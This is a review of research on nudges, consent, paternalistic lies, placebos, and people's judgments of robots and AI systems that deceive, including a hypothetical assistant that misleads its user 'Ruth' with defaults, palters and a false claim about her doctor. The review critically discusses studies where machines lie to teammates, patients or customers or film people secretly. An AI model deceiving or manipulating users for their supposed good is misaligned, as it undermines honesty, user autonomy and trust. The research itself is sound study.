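In *Perceptions of Undue Influence Shed Light on the Folk Conception of Autonomy*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2018) studied when people regard an outside influence as "undue", meaning that it undermines their control over their own decisions. Each participant imagined one of two situations. In one, a man sways the participant against voting for the mayor, with or without giving reasons. He is either a close friend who shares the participant's worldview or an acquaintance whose worldview is unknown.

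In the second, a local health centre recommends a phone app that strongly influences what the participant eats. The app either flashes subliminal images of healthy food or sends several text messages a day with reasons for eating well. The participant either uses the centre regularly and is confident that it shares her interests, or has never used it.

Participants rated the influence from 1 to 100 on three questions. The table shows the average change in ratings when the influencer gave reasons and when the source was trusted.

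| Change in rating | Voting: reasons | Voting: trusted source | Diet app: reasons | Diet app: trusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectionable | −30 | −14 | −14 | −22 |
| Manipulative | −18 | −15 | −22 | −18 |
| Welcome | +26 | +16 | +8 | +28 |

Participants found an influence more acceptable when it came with reasons or from a source they trusted. For the diet app, trust mattered so much that they objected somewhat less to subliminal images from the familiar centre than to reasoned messages from the unfamiliar one. The source mattered just as much to people who described themselves as individualists as to everyone else.

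The app result needs some caution because the participant in the trusted version is also a "health nut", so the app pushes her towards something she already wants. Several texts a day might also be annoying whatever they say. A follow-up with 382 people used the voting story to separate the effects of familiarity and a shared worldview. A shared worldview lowered the "objectionable" rating by about 15 points, and familiarity by about 8. Niker and colleagues did not ask directly whether participants felt less in control, so the link to autonomy is their interpretation. Still, the results suggest that a trusted assistant could use methods on its user that she would object to from a stranger.

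Secrecy may matter less to whether people feel manipulated than philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence would expect. For a master's thesis, *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, Dekker (2024) showed 100 Dutch people an invented energy-saving campaign. Those who thought it bypassed their reasoning, or that its makers did not care about giving reasons, considered it more manipulative. How covert it seemed made no significant difference. This loosely fits the indifference view of Klenk, who co-supervised the thesis. But when Dekker removed the reasons from the campaign, its makers seemed more indifferent, yet the campaign did not seem more manipulative. Participants also often described manipulation, in their own words, as trickery or concealment.

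### Telling people about the nudge

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens conjectured that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right, anyone who uses nudges to help people faces a trade-off between being open about them and making them effective.

The meta-analysis *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from earlier experiments, reported in 23 publications with 15,855 participants in total. Each experiment compared a nudge with an explanatory message to the same nudge without one.

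Across the 55 effects on behaviour, people followed nudges slightly more often when the nudges were disclosed. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). The other 62 effects concerned attitudes, perceptions and intentions, such as trust in whoever set up the nudge or a feeling of lost freedom. Disclosure had no detectable effect on these.

The gain in behaviour of 0.12 is small by the usual standards, and Bruns and colleagues' own checks show that it is fragile, although they describe it as robust and medium-sized. Two corrections for the tendency of small studies to report large effects reduced it to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The gain also disappeared when they looked only at experiments that included a group without a nudge. The evidence that disclosure helps is therefore weak, but there is no sign that it does much harm.

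This applies mainly to defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 effects. Only two of the publications report field experiments. Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024) reviewed much of the same literature and found only a few exceptions to the general pattern. In one, by Gråd and colleagues, disclosing a default reduced the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

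Michaelsen also gives several reasons why disclosure might seem harmless in these experiments without being harmless elsewhere. One is that many participants do not take in the message, so the "transparent" and "covert" groups differ less than their names suggest. In several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the message. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without any disclosure, compared with almost 60% when a message pointed it out.

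The researchers who paid the participants usually also set the default, which often benefited the researchers, for instance by signing participants up for extra unpaid questions. In one disclosure, the researchers told participants that accepting the default would guarantee the success of the research. Some participants may have complied as a favour or to protect their pay. The stakes were also low, so few participants had much reason to get angry.

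People who have just made a choice under a disclosed default generally report about as much autonomy and satisfaction as people who were told nothing. The timing of disclosure may matter more. Michaelsen cites experiments in which telling people in advance did not change their opinion of whoever had set the default, and others in which opinions worsened when people found out afterwards.

### Asking for consent

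Disclosure tells people about an influence but doesn't let them refuse it. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) investigates what happens when people refuse to be nudged and someone nudges them anyway.

The researchers recruited 1,518 UK citizens through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They explained what a nudge is, using the examples of opt-out organ donation and charity newsletters, and asked for consent to a nudge towards a choice that would improve welfare. Of the participants, 1,081 (71%) agreed and 437 (29%) refused. More trusting people were more likely to agree, and people on the political right were less likely to.

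The researchers then nudged all participants, whether or not they had consented, by marking £2 as the default donation. Participants chose a charity from a list of more than 200 and decided how much of their extra survey winnings to give it, from nothing to £10. Those who had consented gave £4.50 on average and those who had refused gave £4.10. The difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a true gap of up to about 90 pence. According to the paper, 68% of those who had consented and 66% of those who had refused stayed with the default. These figures probably include people who picked another amount from a menu, because if 68% of the consenting group had given exactly £2, the rest would have had to give almost the full £10 to bring the group's average to £4.50.

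The researchers then told participants what the experiment had involved. Those who had refused to be nudged learned that the researchers had nudged them anyway. Everyone could then change their donation, but only 7% of those who had refused and 6% of those who had consented wanted to, and average donations stayed the same.

Finally, participants rated their resentment of the nudge, support for it, regret about the donation and happiness, each from 0 to 10. Gerver and colleagues treat these ratings as measures of welfare. Compared with those who had consented, people who had refused reported:

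- 1.3 points more resentment
- 0.85 points less support
- 1.55 points less happiness
- 0.26 points more regret, a difference that was not significant after adjustment for participants' backgrounds

When the researchers compared each person who had refused with a similar person who had consented, all four gaps were somewhat larger. They conclude that nudging people against their will lowers their welfare even if it does not change what they do. They argue that people have an interest in controlling whether others nudge them, and that ignoring a refusal can wrong them even if the nudge fails. They also consider another explanation, that the default did influence people, who then felt uncomfortable taking money back from a charity.

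The word "lowers" is too strong for this design, because participants sorted themselves into the two groups and those who refused may have been less happy to begin with. The researchers measured happiness only once, at the end. The happiness gap was also larger than the resentment gap, which would be odd if a £2 default had caused both. In a better test, the researchers would have respected a random selection of the refusals and compared those participants with the ones whose refusals they ignored. The resentment finding is more convincing because that question was about the nudge itself.

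Banerjee says in a summary from VU Amsterdam that asking for consent does not make a nudge less effective. The experiment cannot establish this, because the researchers asked every participant for consent and had no comparison group.

Participants' resentment appeared in the ratings they gave after the researchers admitted what they had done, but not in their donations. A company that ignored its users' refusals, didn't tell them and tracked only their behaviour would probably think its product was successful.

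### What consent and disclosure can repair

Gerver and colleagues argue that consent can make even a manipulative nudge permissible, because the person has waived her right not to be manipulated. They think general consent is enough, just as someone can agree to hypnosis without knowing how the hypnotist will proceed. Ruth could therefore tell her assistant to use defaults on her without hearing about each one. They accept that her consent would make the influence less wrong but not less manipulative. Ruth might change her mind once she felt the pressure, so she would need an easy way to withdraw. Participants in Gerver and colleagues' experiment could withdraw by closing the browser, but none did, probably because they wanted to be paid.

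In this experiment, 29% of users refused. An honest designer would have to respect those refusals, and some of these users would then make the choice that the nudge would have prevented.

The design of a consent request can also influence people's answers. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) randomly varied the cookie banners that people saw while browsing. With neutral banners, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When some options were hidden behind extra clicks, many users switched to whichever options were easier to reach. A high rate of consent may therefore mostly reflect how easy the accept button was to reach.

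People may also agree to something without feeling that they know what they have agreed to. Rachel Schlund and Vanessa Bohns study this problem in an article announced by the journal newsletter OBHDP (2025). Their example is Verizon New England, which in the early 2000s required employees to use company phones with GPS and could then track them on and off company property.

Disclosing a default removes the secrecy but not the pressure, so the default can still work. Ruth's pills, for example, arrive every month whether or not she knows why. A lie stops working once it is disclosed, so experiments on disclosed defaults offer little evidence about whether people would accept being lied to for their own good.

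## Experiments on lies told for the listener's own good

Psychologists have studied how people react when they learn that someone lied to them for their own good. The liars in these experiments are human, or seem to be, so the results are a baseline for how people might react to lies from AI. If people resent such a lie from a friend or a doctor, there is little reason to expect them to welcome it from an AI assistant.

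Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) provide the fullest evidence in *Paternalistic lies*, which reports seven studies with 2,260 people. They conclude that people penalise paternalistic lies but appreciate lies that clearly leave them better off. The studies support the first conclusion well, but the evidence for the second is weaker than the paper suggests.

### A lie about a coin

The first experiment, which Lupoli (2018), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying*, describes in detail, involved 192 adults from a city in the north-eastern United States. It went as follows:

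1. Each participant learned that she was the "Receiver" and that her anonymous partner was the "Sender". In fact there was no partner, and a computer played the part.
2. The computer supposedly flipped a coin that only the Sender could see. The Sender then sent a message saying that it had landed on heads, or that it had landed on tails.
3. The participant chose heads or tails. She knew that her prize depended on whether she was right, but she did not know what the prizes were.
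4. The researchers then showed her what the Sender had known. The coin had landed on heads, so a Sender who reported tails had lied. The Sender had also known that Receivers almost always follow the message, and which prize each answer would bring.
5. The participant rated the Sender from 1 to 7 on statements such as "The Sender had good intentions", and the researchers averaged the answers into a score for moral character.

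For about half of the participants, the truth led to one gamble and the lie to another. The gambles were a 50% chance of $1 and a 25% chance of $2.25, which people in a pilot study had liked about equally, and the researchers varied which one went with the lie. A Sender who lied was therefore guessing at the participant's taste for risk, like a doctor who lies to get a patient to choose the safer treatment. For the other half, the truth brought one ticket for a gamble and the lie brought two tickets for the same gamble.

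| Effect of the lie | Moral rating of honest Sender | Moral rating of lying Sender |
|---|---|---|
| A different gamble, about equally attractive | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| Two tickets instead of one | 3.99 | 4.54 |

The paternalistic lie lowered the Sender's rating by 1.3 points. The lie that brought a second ticket raised it by about half a point, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later experiment with 534 people, a lie of this second kind left people happier than the truth did but did not significantly improve their moral judgment of the liar.

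Senders who told paternalistic lies also scored lower than honest Senders when the prizes were different. When the choice was between gift cards for McDonald's and Whole Foods, liars scored 3.50 and honest Senders 5.26. When it was between $10 that day and $30 in three months, liars scored 3.67 and honest Senders 5.40.

The game may exaggerate this penalty. A doctor who lies about a risk usually knows something about medicine and the patient, but the Sender knew nothing about the Receiver and had no evident reason to prefer either prize. To the participant, lying to swap one prize for another that was no better on average could easily look pointless or mischievous. When Lupoli and colleagues had 148 people play the Sender, the 44 who lied agreed, on average, that they had acted in the Receiver's interest, but the Receivers had no way of knowing this. The stakes were also tiny, since only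 one participant, picked at random, received her prize.

A sixth study therefore gave 388 people more realistic stories to read. In one, a person trying to lose weight asks her friend Jill what to order at Jill's favourite restaurant. Jill says her favourite dish is the salad, when it is really the double cheeseburger. Some participants read that the friends had already discussed the wish to avoid temptation, and others that they never had. Across this story and two others, about a colleague and a doctor, liars scored 4.54 when they knew the target's wishes and 3.99 when they were guessing.

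The study shows that people view the same lie more favorably when the liar has asked first, so Ruth's general consent might make her assistant's lies more acceptable. The study cannot show that people welcome a lie even from someone who knows their wishes, because the researchers did not include an honest friend for comparison.

### Why people resent these lies

In the experiment with 534 people, the researchers measured three possible reasons for the resentment. Compared with people who had heard the truth, the targets of paternalistic lies:

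- were less inclined to believe that the Sender was trying to do what was best for them, by about 1.9 points out of 7
- were more inclined to say that the Sender had violated their autonomy, by 1 point
- were more inclined to say that the Sender had misjudged which outcome they wanted, by about 1.3 points

Doubt about the Sender's intentions statistically accounted for between 0.6 and 1.1 points of the 1.7-point drop in moral rating, while each of the other two reasons accounted for less than 0.3. This analysis is correlational, and participants who already disliked the Sender may have answered all three questions harshly.

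The complaint about misjudged wishes is odd because the researchers had varied which prize went with the lie, so liars cannot have guessed wrong much more often than honest Senders did. Lupoli and colleagues suspected reactance, the tendency to like an outcome less when someone else has imposed it. To test this, they asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months, and later had them play the game in a laboratory.

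Participants who were told the truth rated their satisfaction with their prize at 5.49 out of 7, compared with 4.65 for those who were lied to. The gap was about as large among people who got the prize they had said they wanted, so a good outcome did not cancel the effect of the lie. The outcome did matter more than honesty, since people who got their preferred prize through a lie were somewhat more satisfied (5.30) than people who got the other prize through the truth (4.75), although this difference was only marginally significant.

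### Explaining that one meant well

In the fifth study, with 528 people, some Senders added a personal note to their message claiming good intentions: "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." Participants could then take up to $10 from a bonus the Sender might win, with no gain to themselves. On average, they took $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from honest Senders.

The note raised the moral rating of liars from 4.31 to 4.74, still well below the 5.28 for honest Senders. It did not reduce the punishment or improve participants' mood. In a Chicago Booth press release, *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine says that participants "simply did not believe the word of those who told paternalistic lies". That slightly overstates the result, since the note did improve moral ratings. The note also arrived with the lie, so it was not quite the same as an explanation given after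 the lie was discovered. In the stories about Jill and the others, where the explanation came afterwards, it raised the rating of paternalistic liars only from 3.89 to 4.08.

The seventh study removed the need to take the liar's word for it. Its 206 participants read about three people:

- a government official who denies a security threat so that the public will not worry
- a financial adviser who falsely tells a client that she does not qualify for a risky fund
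- a doctor who holds out false hope of an experimental treatment for a dying spouse

For half the participants, the narrator added that the liar was sincerely trying to do what was best. This raised the average moral rating from 3.53 to 3.76, still below the midpoint of 4. Evidently, most people do not find such a lie acceptable even when the story presents the liar's good intentions as fact. The addition raised ratings for the official and the adviser but not for the doctor. Judging from the reported averages, the doctor scored about 4 in both versions, higher than the other two, so participants may have assumed from the start that he meant well.

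### Trusting someone's kindness and trusting their word

A person who has told a well-meant lie may also be harder to trust afterwards. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, found that well-meant lies increase benevolence-based trust but reduce integrity-based trust. Benevolence-based trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone because one believes she means well. Integrity-based trust is a willingness to rely on someone because one believes she is honest.

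A similar coin game had different payoffs. If the Sender told the truth, the Sender earned $2 and the participant nothing. If the Sender lied, the Sender earned $1.75 and the participant $1. The participant then received $1, which she could keep or pass to the Sender. If she passed it, it grew to $3, and the Sender could return half or keep it all.

When a Sender had lied for their benefit, 56% of participants passed the dollar, compared with 32% when the Sender had told the selfish truth. Gratitude does not explain the difference, because people who had only read about how a Sender treated someone else showed the same pattern (39% and 21%). Participants also trusted liars more when the lie benefited both sides (59%, compared with 36% for honest Senders), so the lie did not have to cost the liar anything. *Are liars ethical?* (2014), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that people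 consider someone who lies to help others more moral than someone who tells a selfish truth.

All of these comparisons were between a kind liar and a truth-teller whose honesty left the other person with nothing. In another experiment, with 312 people, Levine and Schweitzer varied kindness and honesty separately. Kind Senders who had lied received money from 48% of participants, and kind Senders who had been honest received it from 47%. For selfish Senders, the figures were 24% and 26%. Kindness therefore increased trust, while lying had no effect on whether participants gave money, although they said they trusted liars slightly less.

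The last experiment, with 457 people, tested integrity-based trust. Participants read how a Sender had behaved with four earlier partners. The Sender had either told the truth every time, even though it cost the partner money, or lied every time to the partner's benefit. Some participants then played the money-passing game with the Sender. Others received the Sender's report on whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even. They knew the Sender could profit from a false report. They could either rely on the report, earning $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, or check it and earn a guaranteed $1.

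| | Honest record | Record of well-meant lies |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the money | 40% | 57% |
| Relied on the report | 57% | 37% |

In a pilot study, 31% of participants relied on a report from someone they knew nothing about. The comparison is rough because the pilot used a different group of people, but it suggests that someone with a record of helpful lies is about as credible as a stranger, without the extra credibility that an honest record would have earned.

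Someone who finds out that a friend lied to spare her feelings might therefore lend the friend money as readily as before, but check what the friend tells her. That may be tolerable between friends, but it would be much more serious for a doctor, or for an AI assistant that people use mainly as a source of information. A paternalistic lie could do even more damage, because it also makes people doubt that the liar means well.

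These experiments reveal little about how trust develops over months of repeated lies. *Moral Judgments of Unconditional Honesty* (2023) notes that research on morally motivated lies has concentrated on single acts of honesty or dishonesty. The experiment that used a record of four decisions goes slightly further, but its participants only read about those decisions. People might judge an assistant more harshly for a policy of misleading its user whenever this seems helpful than for a single lapse. The researchers also always revealed the lie, so their results describe reactions to discovery, though many people who are told well-meant lies never discover them.

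### Lies that most people accept

People approve of some well-meant lies outside the laboratory. Levine (2022), in *Community standards of deception*, concludes that people consider a lie ethical when it prevents unnecessary harm. She explains in Chicago Booth's *Eight ways lying seen as moral* that whether the harm is unnecessary depends on how much pain the truth would cause and whether knowing the truth has any lasting value, for example because the person could learn from it.

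In one of her studies, a manager knows which employees will lose their jobs within a month, and one of them asks for news on a Friday afternoon. Just under 23% of participants said it was acceptable for the manager to lie. The share was 52% when participants read that the employee was getting married the next day. The truth would spoil the wedding, and the employee would find out soon anyway.

Levine identified eight kinds of situation in which most respondents accepted lying. In four of them, the lie is acceptable because of the listener's condition or circumstances:

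- she is emotionally fragile
- she is close to death
- the truth would confuse her, as it might confuse someone with dementia
- she needs to concentrate on something important

The other four are lies that help someone save face in public, lies about trivial things, lies about matters of opinion, and lies about things the listener cannot control.

Participants gave similar answers whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the target or an outside judge. One said she would want friends to tell her the truth about her outfit while she could still change, but not once she was out, when it would only ruin her evening.

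This seems to conflict with the resentment that Lupoli and colleagues found, but both results make sense if people judge a lie by whether the target would have chosen it. The liar has little to guess when almost everyone would want the same thing, such as getting two tickets instead of one or not being told on their wedding day that they look plain. Which of two gambles someone prefers, or whether they want encouragement or criticism before a speech, depends on the person, so a liar who hasn't asked is imposing her own preference. Lupoli describes the difference as one of degree, since a liar can know more or less about what the target wants.

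By this standard, most people would probably approve of the police officer who tells a widow that her husband died instantly, because the truth would hurt her and she could do nothing with it. Far fewer would approve of the message telling Ruth that her doctor checks her pills every morning. Learning that nobody is checking would not hurt her, and she can still decide whether to take the pills.

Even so, 48% of participants did not endorse the lie told to the employee on the eve of the wedding. Someone who decides when to lie by what most people accept will sometimes lie to a person who would have preferred the truth.

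### Placebos

Medicine is a harder case because the lie itself may help. A placebo, such as a sugar pill, has no active ingredient but can relieve pain because the patient expects it to. Doctors therefore have a reason to mislead patients about placebos, although some patients benefit even when they know they are taking one.

Pugh, Kahane and colleagues (2015), in *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, asked 200 Americans about a doctor who has no effective drug for a patient with a bad cold or chronic neck pain. The doctor believes that a sugar pill would help, and would help most if the patient thought it was a real drug.

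| Share who found it acceptable | Cold | Neck pain |
|---|---|---|
| Say the pill is an active drug | 11.5% | 13% |
| Say only that it has helped others | 50.5% | 55% |
| Prescribe nothing and explain that no drug exists | 91% | 82.5% |

The second option is a palter, a true but misleading statement. Respondents accepted it about four times as often as the lie, although both would lead the patient to take the same pill with the same false belief. When asked about deception in general, 42.5% said that deceiving someone with false information is worse than deceiving them with selected truths, and 41.5% said that the two are morally equivalent. The coin experiments used only false statements, so they may overestimate how much people would object to the exaggerated stroke warning on Ruth's phone.

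Patients are fairly open to placebos. Hull, Colloca and colleagues surveyed 853 patients in northern California by telephone for *Patients' attitudes about the use of placebo treatments*. According to I.M. Matters' *Survey finds many patients OK with placebos in primary care* (2013), only 21.9% said doctors should never recommend placebos, and support was higher when doctors used them openly.

Concealment also affects how much patients expect to trust their doctor afterwards. Wolter and Kleinmann (2018), in *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, asked 129 patients at a German pain clinic to imagine that a doctor had prescribed "a powerful pain medication" which turned out to be a placebo. In another version, the doctor had said it might be a powerful drug or a placebo. The patients rated how much trust in the doctor they would lose, from 0 (none) to 10 (all of it).

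| Pain after two weeks | Hidden placebo | Disclosed possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Unchanged | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Worse | 7.7 | 4.8 |

Patients said they would lose more trust in a doctor who hid a placebo that worked than in one who openly discussed a placebo after which their pain got worse. As in the experiment with preferred prizes, a good result softens the reaction to deception but does not remove it. However, the answers varied widely, and the patients were predicting their reactions to an imaginary doctor.

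Other surveys also find people divided. In *Explaining placebo effects in an online survey study*, 19.2% of 401 participants said that deception is always right if the doctor assumes it will benefit the patient, and 22.8% said that it never is. People may object to the deception even if they think it works. Respondents in *Do patients with fibromyalgia syndrome and healthy people differ in their opinions* rated concealed placebos among the most effective ways of using the placebo effect, but also as the least acceptable. In the focus groups of *When and Why Placebo-Prescribing Is Acceptable and Unacceptable*, opponents argued that doctors who deceive patients can't be trusted and shut them out of decisions about their care. Some opponents also thought that only gullible or childish people respond to placebos, and did not want doctors to treat them as gullible or childish.

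Levine remarks that research often finds that people who tell lies approve of them when the targets do not. Doctors who use placebos seem to fit this pattern. In *Understanding and leveraging placebo and nocebo effects in perioperative care*, a survey of German-speaking anaesthetists, 49.3% said they had secretly given a placebo at least once, for example salt water labelled as a painkiller. Only 7.6% of these had told patients beforehand that it might happen. Among all respondents, 31% thought doctors should give inert substances only with the patient's knowledge, and 5.7% considered the practice entirely unacceptable.

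## Experiments on robots and AI systems that deceive

In experiments with human liars, people tend to resent a well-meant lie based on a guess about what they want, and to accept one that spares someone pointless pain. There are fewer experiments on machines that lie, and most of them predate the everyday use of chatbots, so participants were judging an imaginary robot or "machine" unlike anything they had dealt with.

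Many of these studies also describe lies that serve someone other than the person misled, such as an employer or a rescue team. These lies are not paternalistic, and people who approve of them might still object if their assistant lied to them for their own good.

### Whether people hold machines to a different standard

In one of the first of these experiments, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group of 49 had a human teammate and judged whether they themselves could mislead that person. A second group of 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate. The remaining 48 had a robot teammate and judged whether they could mislead the robot. Everyone considered three situations:

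- A rescuer falsely reports that one area is already searched and clear, so that the teammate goes elsewhere without a long discussion.
- The teammate asks why the rescuer is taking such a roundabout route. Rubble in several places is the real reason, but the rescuer says that a certain door is blocked, which is untrue but quicker to explain.
- The rescuer has no key to a locked door and blocks the teammate's path, so that the teammate has to take a longer route and unlock it.

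Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they agreed that each action was fine. Most either agreed or disagreed and few were in the middle, so an average would describe hardly anyone. The answers were almost identical for human and robot deceivers. Overall, the share of positive answers was about 10 percentage points higher when the robot was misled. About 60% accepted the lie about the door if the teammate was a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would later find out, support for this lie fell in the other two groups but not in the robot-teammate group.

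The paper reports no significance tests, and with about 50 people in each group, a gap of 10 points could be due to chance. The questions were also leading. Participants had to say whether it was fine to give untrue information "since it achieves greater teaming performance", which gave them a reason to agree, yet many still refused.

The rescuer could also justify the route to the teammate with a true reason that had played no part in choosing it. Only 15% of the group with a human teammate opposed this. Support was about 10 points higher when a robot gave the explanation, and about 20 points higher when a robot received it. The survey on placebos found a similar tolerance for true but misleading statements. Perhaps few people would object if an AI assistant justified its advice in much the same way, with a true reason it had not used.

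These lies were for the good of the team and the earthquake victims, and the blocked path left the teammate worse off. The study therefore shows that people disagree about lying for a common goal, whoever tells the lie. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), from Kambhampati's research group, describes white lies in its preface as part of what holds human society together but calls it unclear whether we want AI agents to tell them.

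A larger experiment, reported in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023), also found little difference between human and machine deceivers. The researchers recruited 810 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and kept the 424 who finished and passed the attention checks. Each participant read five stories, about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company's spokesperson and a government's spokesperson. The deceiver was either a human or an AI system. Participants were asked to imagine being the person misled, the person who gained, or neither.

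In one story, a marketing machine notices that many people think a quarter is more than a third, and uses this to design an offer that looks better than a competitor's. The machine never gives false information, so this is a palter, like the stroke warning on Ruth's phone. But the warning is meant to help Ruth, whereas the offer helps the company at the customer's expense. In all five jobs, the deceiver worked for a manager, company, client or government, and the person misled never gained.

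Participants rated from 0 to 10 how morally permissible the behaviour was, how far they would trust the deceiver, and how willing they would be to hire it if they could afford to. Ratings of AI and human deceivers differed by an estimated 0.03 points or less on all three questions, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. A large difference is therefore unlikely, at least for these stories. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the deceivers as doing their jobs, and applied the same rule to a machine as to a person in the same job.

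The question about acquiring the services comes closer than most to measuring demand for a deceptive assistant, but the answers are hard to believe. People asked to imagine gaining from the deception were no more willing to buy than people given no role in the story (a difference of −0.04 points). Those asked to imagine being misled were only 0.28 points less willing than the group with no role, and the difference was not statistically significant. Participants probably did not imagine themselves in the role and rated the story as observers. Otherwise, the results would mean that people would pay for a machine that deceives them for someone else's profit almost as readily as for one that profits them by deceiving others.

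In an experiment by Mell and colleagues, which Sarkadi and colleagues cite, participants who had been through a tough negotiation became more willing to let an AI system deceive on their behalf. This suggests that a role affects people's attitudes more once they have experienced it.

### High ratings from religious participants

Sarkadi and colleagues also found that more religious participants considered deception more permissible, trusted deceivers more and were more willing to buy their services. Estimated willingness to buy was about 3 points higher for someone who chose 10 for religiosity than for someone who chose 0. The researchers consider this finding important and suggest that religion could shape how societies adopt AI.

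The data are better explained by some people's tendency to choose high numbers on any scale. They would give high ratings for permissibility, for blame and for their own religiosity, which would make the three appear related. Religiosity predicted higher answers to all seven questions in the analysis, including the three about blame. More religious participants held the deceiver, the beneficiary and the AI's makers more responsible, although people who find a deception more permissible would normally blame those behind it less.

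The sample's averages for religiosity, conservatism and social status were all close to 6.5 out of 10, which is consistent with this explanation. Social status predicted higher ratings for permissibility, trust and willingness to buy, but did not significantly predict blame. The researchers could test the explanation by comparing each participant's answers with that participant's average. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that religious people are more open to deceptive AI. The paper also states that conservatives trusted deceivers more, but its regression table shows no such effect.

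### Who gains from the lie

Approval of robot deception varied enormously in an experiment by Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. They recruited 507 people through Prolific and kept 498 after screening, who rated their own experience with robots at 24.5 out of 100 on average. Each read one of three stories, based on the philosopher John Danaher's three types of robot deception:

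- In *external state deception*, a robot misrepresents something in the outside world. A care robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease and asks when her husband will be home. He died three years ago. The robot tells her he will be home soon.
- In *superficial state deception*, a robot appears to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. A robot in a shop helps Anita carry a couch and says it will be "really sore tomorrow", though it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help.
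- In *hidden state deception*, a robot conceals an ability that it has. A guest called Alex rents a house with a cleaning robot, which secretly records video while Alex is there.

Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100, said whether it was deceptive, and explained in their own words how they would justify it. The researchers sorted these explanations into common themes. The last two columns show how many people gave a justification that fit one of these themes and how many said nothing could justify the behaviour.

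| Story | Average approval | Called it deceptive | Gave a common justification | Called it unjustifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to Maria | +22.7 | 93 of 169 | 98 | 10 |
| Feigned soreness | −39.3 | 92 of 166 | 45 | 38 |
| Secret filming | −74.6 | 117 of 161 | 38 | 58 |

Of the 98 people who justified the lie to Maria, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. For the feigned soreness, 44 of 45 said the robot was trying to bond with its co-workers. For the filming, 23 mentioned robberies or safety and 15 suggested that someone was checking the quality of the cleaning.

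Rosero and colleagues conclude that people distinguish between the three types and may accept external state deception in some contexts. The experiment cannot show that the type of deception caused the difference, because each type was presented in a different story. Maria's robot lies for her benefit. Alex loses a good deal of privacy by being filmed and gains nothing obvious, and Anita and her colleague end up doing the robot's work. Participants may well have judged the stories by who gained and who suffered, with little thought to whether the robot was hiding an ability or inventing one. If Maria's robot had lied to keep her from complaining to the care company, participants would presumably have found external state deception much less acceptable.

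In the discussion section of *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, the researchers acknowledge that each type of deception was represented by only one story and that the stories differed in other ways. They suggest writing scenarios that can illustrate any of the three types with small changes. They also raise the possibility that people disliked the feigned soreness because it left a human to do the robot's share of the work. A small, longer-term study by van Maris and colleagues found that a robot's feigned emotions did not affect older adults' attachment to it.

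Lying is also unusually easy to justify in Maria's story. The robot has to answer, since she would otherwise ask again, and it cannot call her doctor every time. She would not remember the truth, and hearing it might hurt her. In Levine's research on human lies, most people accepted lying to someone whom the truth would only confuse. Even so, average approval of the robot's lie was modest, and ratings varied so widely (a standard deviation of 59) that many participants must have disapproved.

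Only 93 of 169 participants called the lie to Maria deceptive, although the robot states something it knows to be false. Some may have reserved the word for bad intentions, as people seem to do with "manipulative". Others may not have realised they were judging the lie, since only 110 named it when the researchers asked which behaviour they had been judging. For the other two stories, 97 of 161 named the filming and 120 of 166 named the feigned soreness.

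### Robot teachers who lie to their pupils

*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues from Pennsylvania State University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports three online surveys about lies meant to help the person misled. The researchers ran the surveys in January and February 2023 and kept the answers of 86, 82 and 78 people. The first survey described human teachers, and the second described robots. The third used the same robot stories and added videos to all but one.

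In one story, a 70-year-old is learning to sort pills, and the teacher gives false encouragement when it goes badly. In another, a swimming teacher promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, but does not intend to. In the other two, someone playing the board game Connect 4 deliberately makes bad moves, or lets the opponent cheat, so that a child or an older adult can win. The researchers varied how well the learner was doing and whether the learner was calm or upset. The table gives the share of answers, not of people, that accepted deception.

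| | Human teacher | Robot, text | Robot, mostly video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% |
| Connect 4, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Connect 4, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Participants were far more tolerant of deception in the games than in the risky lessons. The most common objection to lying about the pills was that mistakes could be fatal. When a human taught swimming, opponents worried most that deception would traumatise the child and teach them to distrust adults. Those who accepted losing on purpose said it was only a game, or that it kept the other player happy and engaged. Opponents said children need to learn to lose. About a fifth of those who opposed a human letting an older adult win called it insulting and patronising, which resembles the philosophical objection to paternalism.

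The researchers caution that the stories differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of risk, but they later name risk and age as important factors. Their evidence on age comes partly from learners who were calm and doing well. When these learners had a human teacher, 30% accepted deceiving the child but not the older adult, and 8% accepted deceiving the older adult but not the child. The task could explain this difference, since the child was swimming and the adult was sorting pills.

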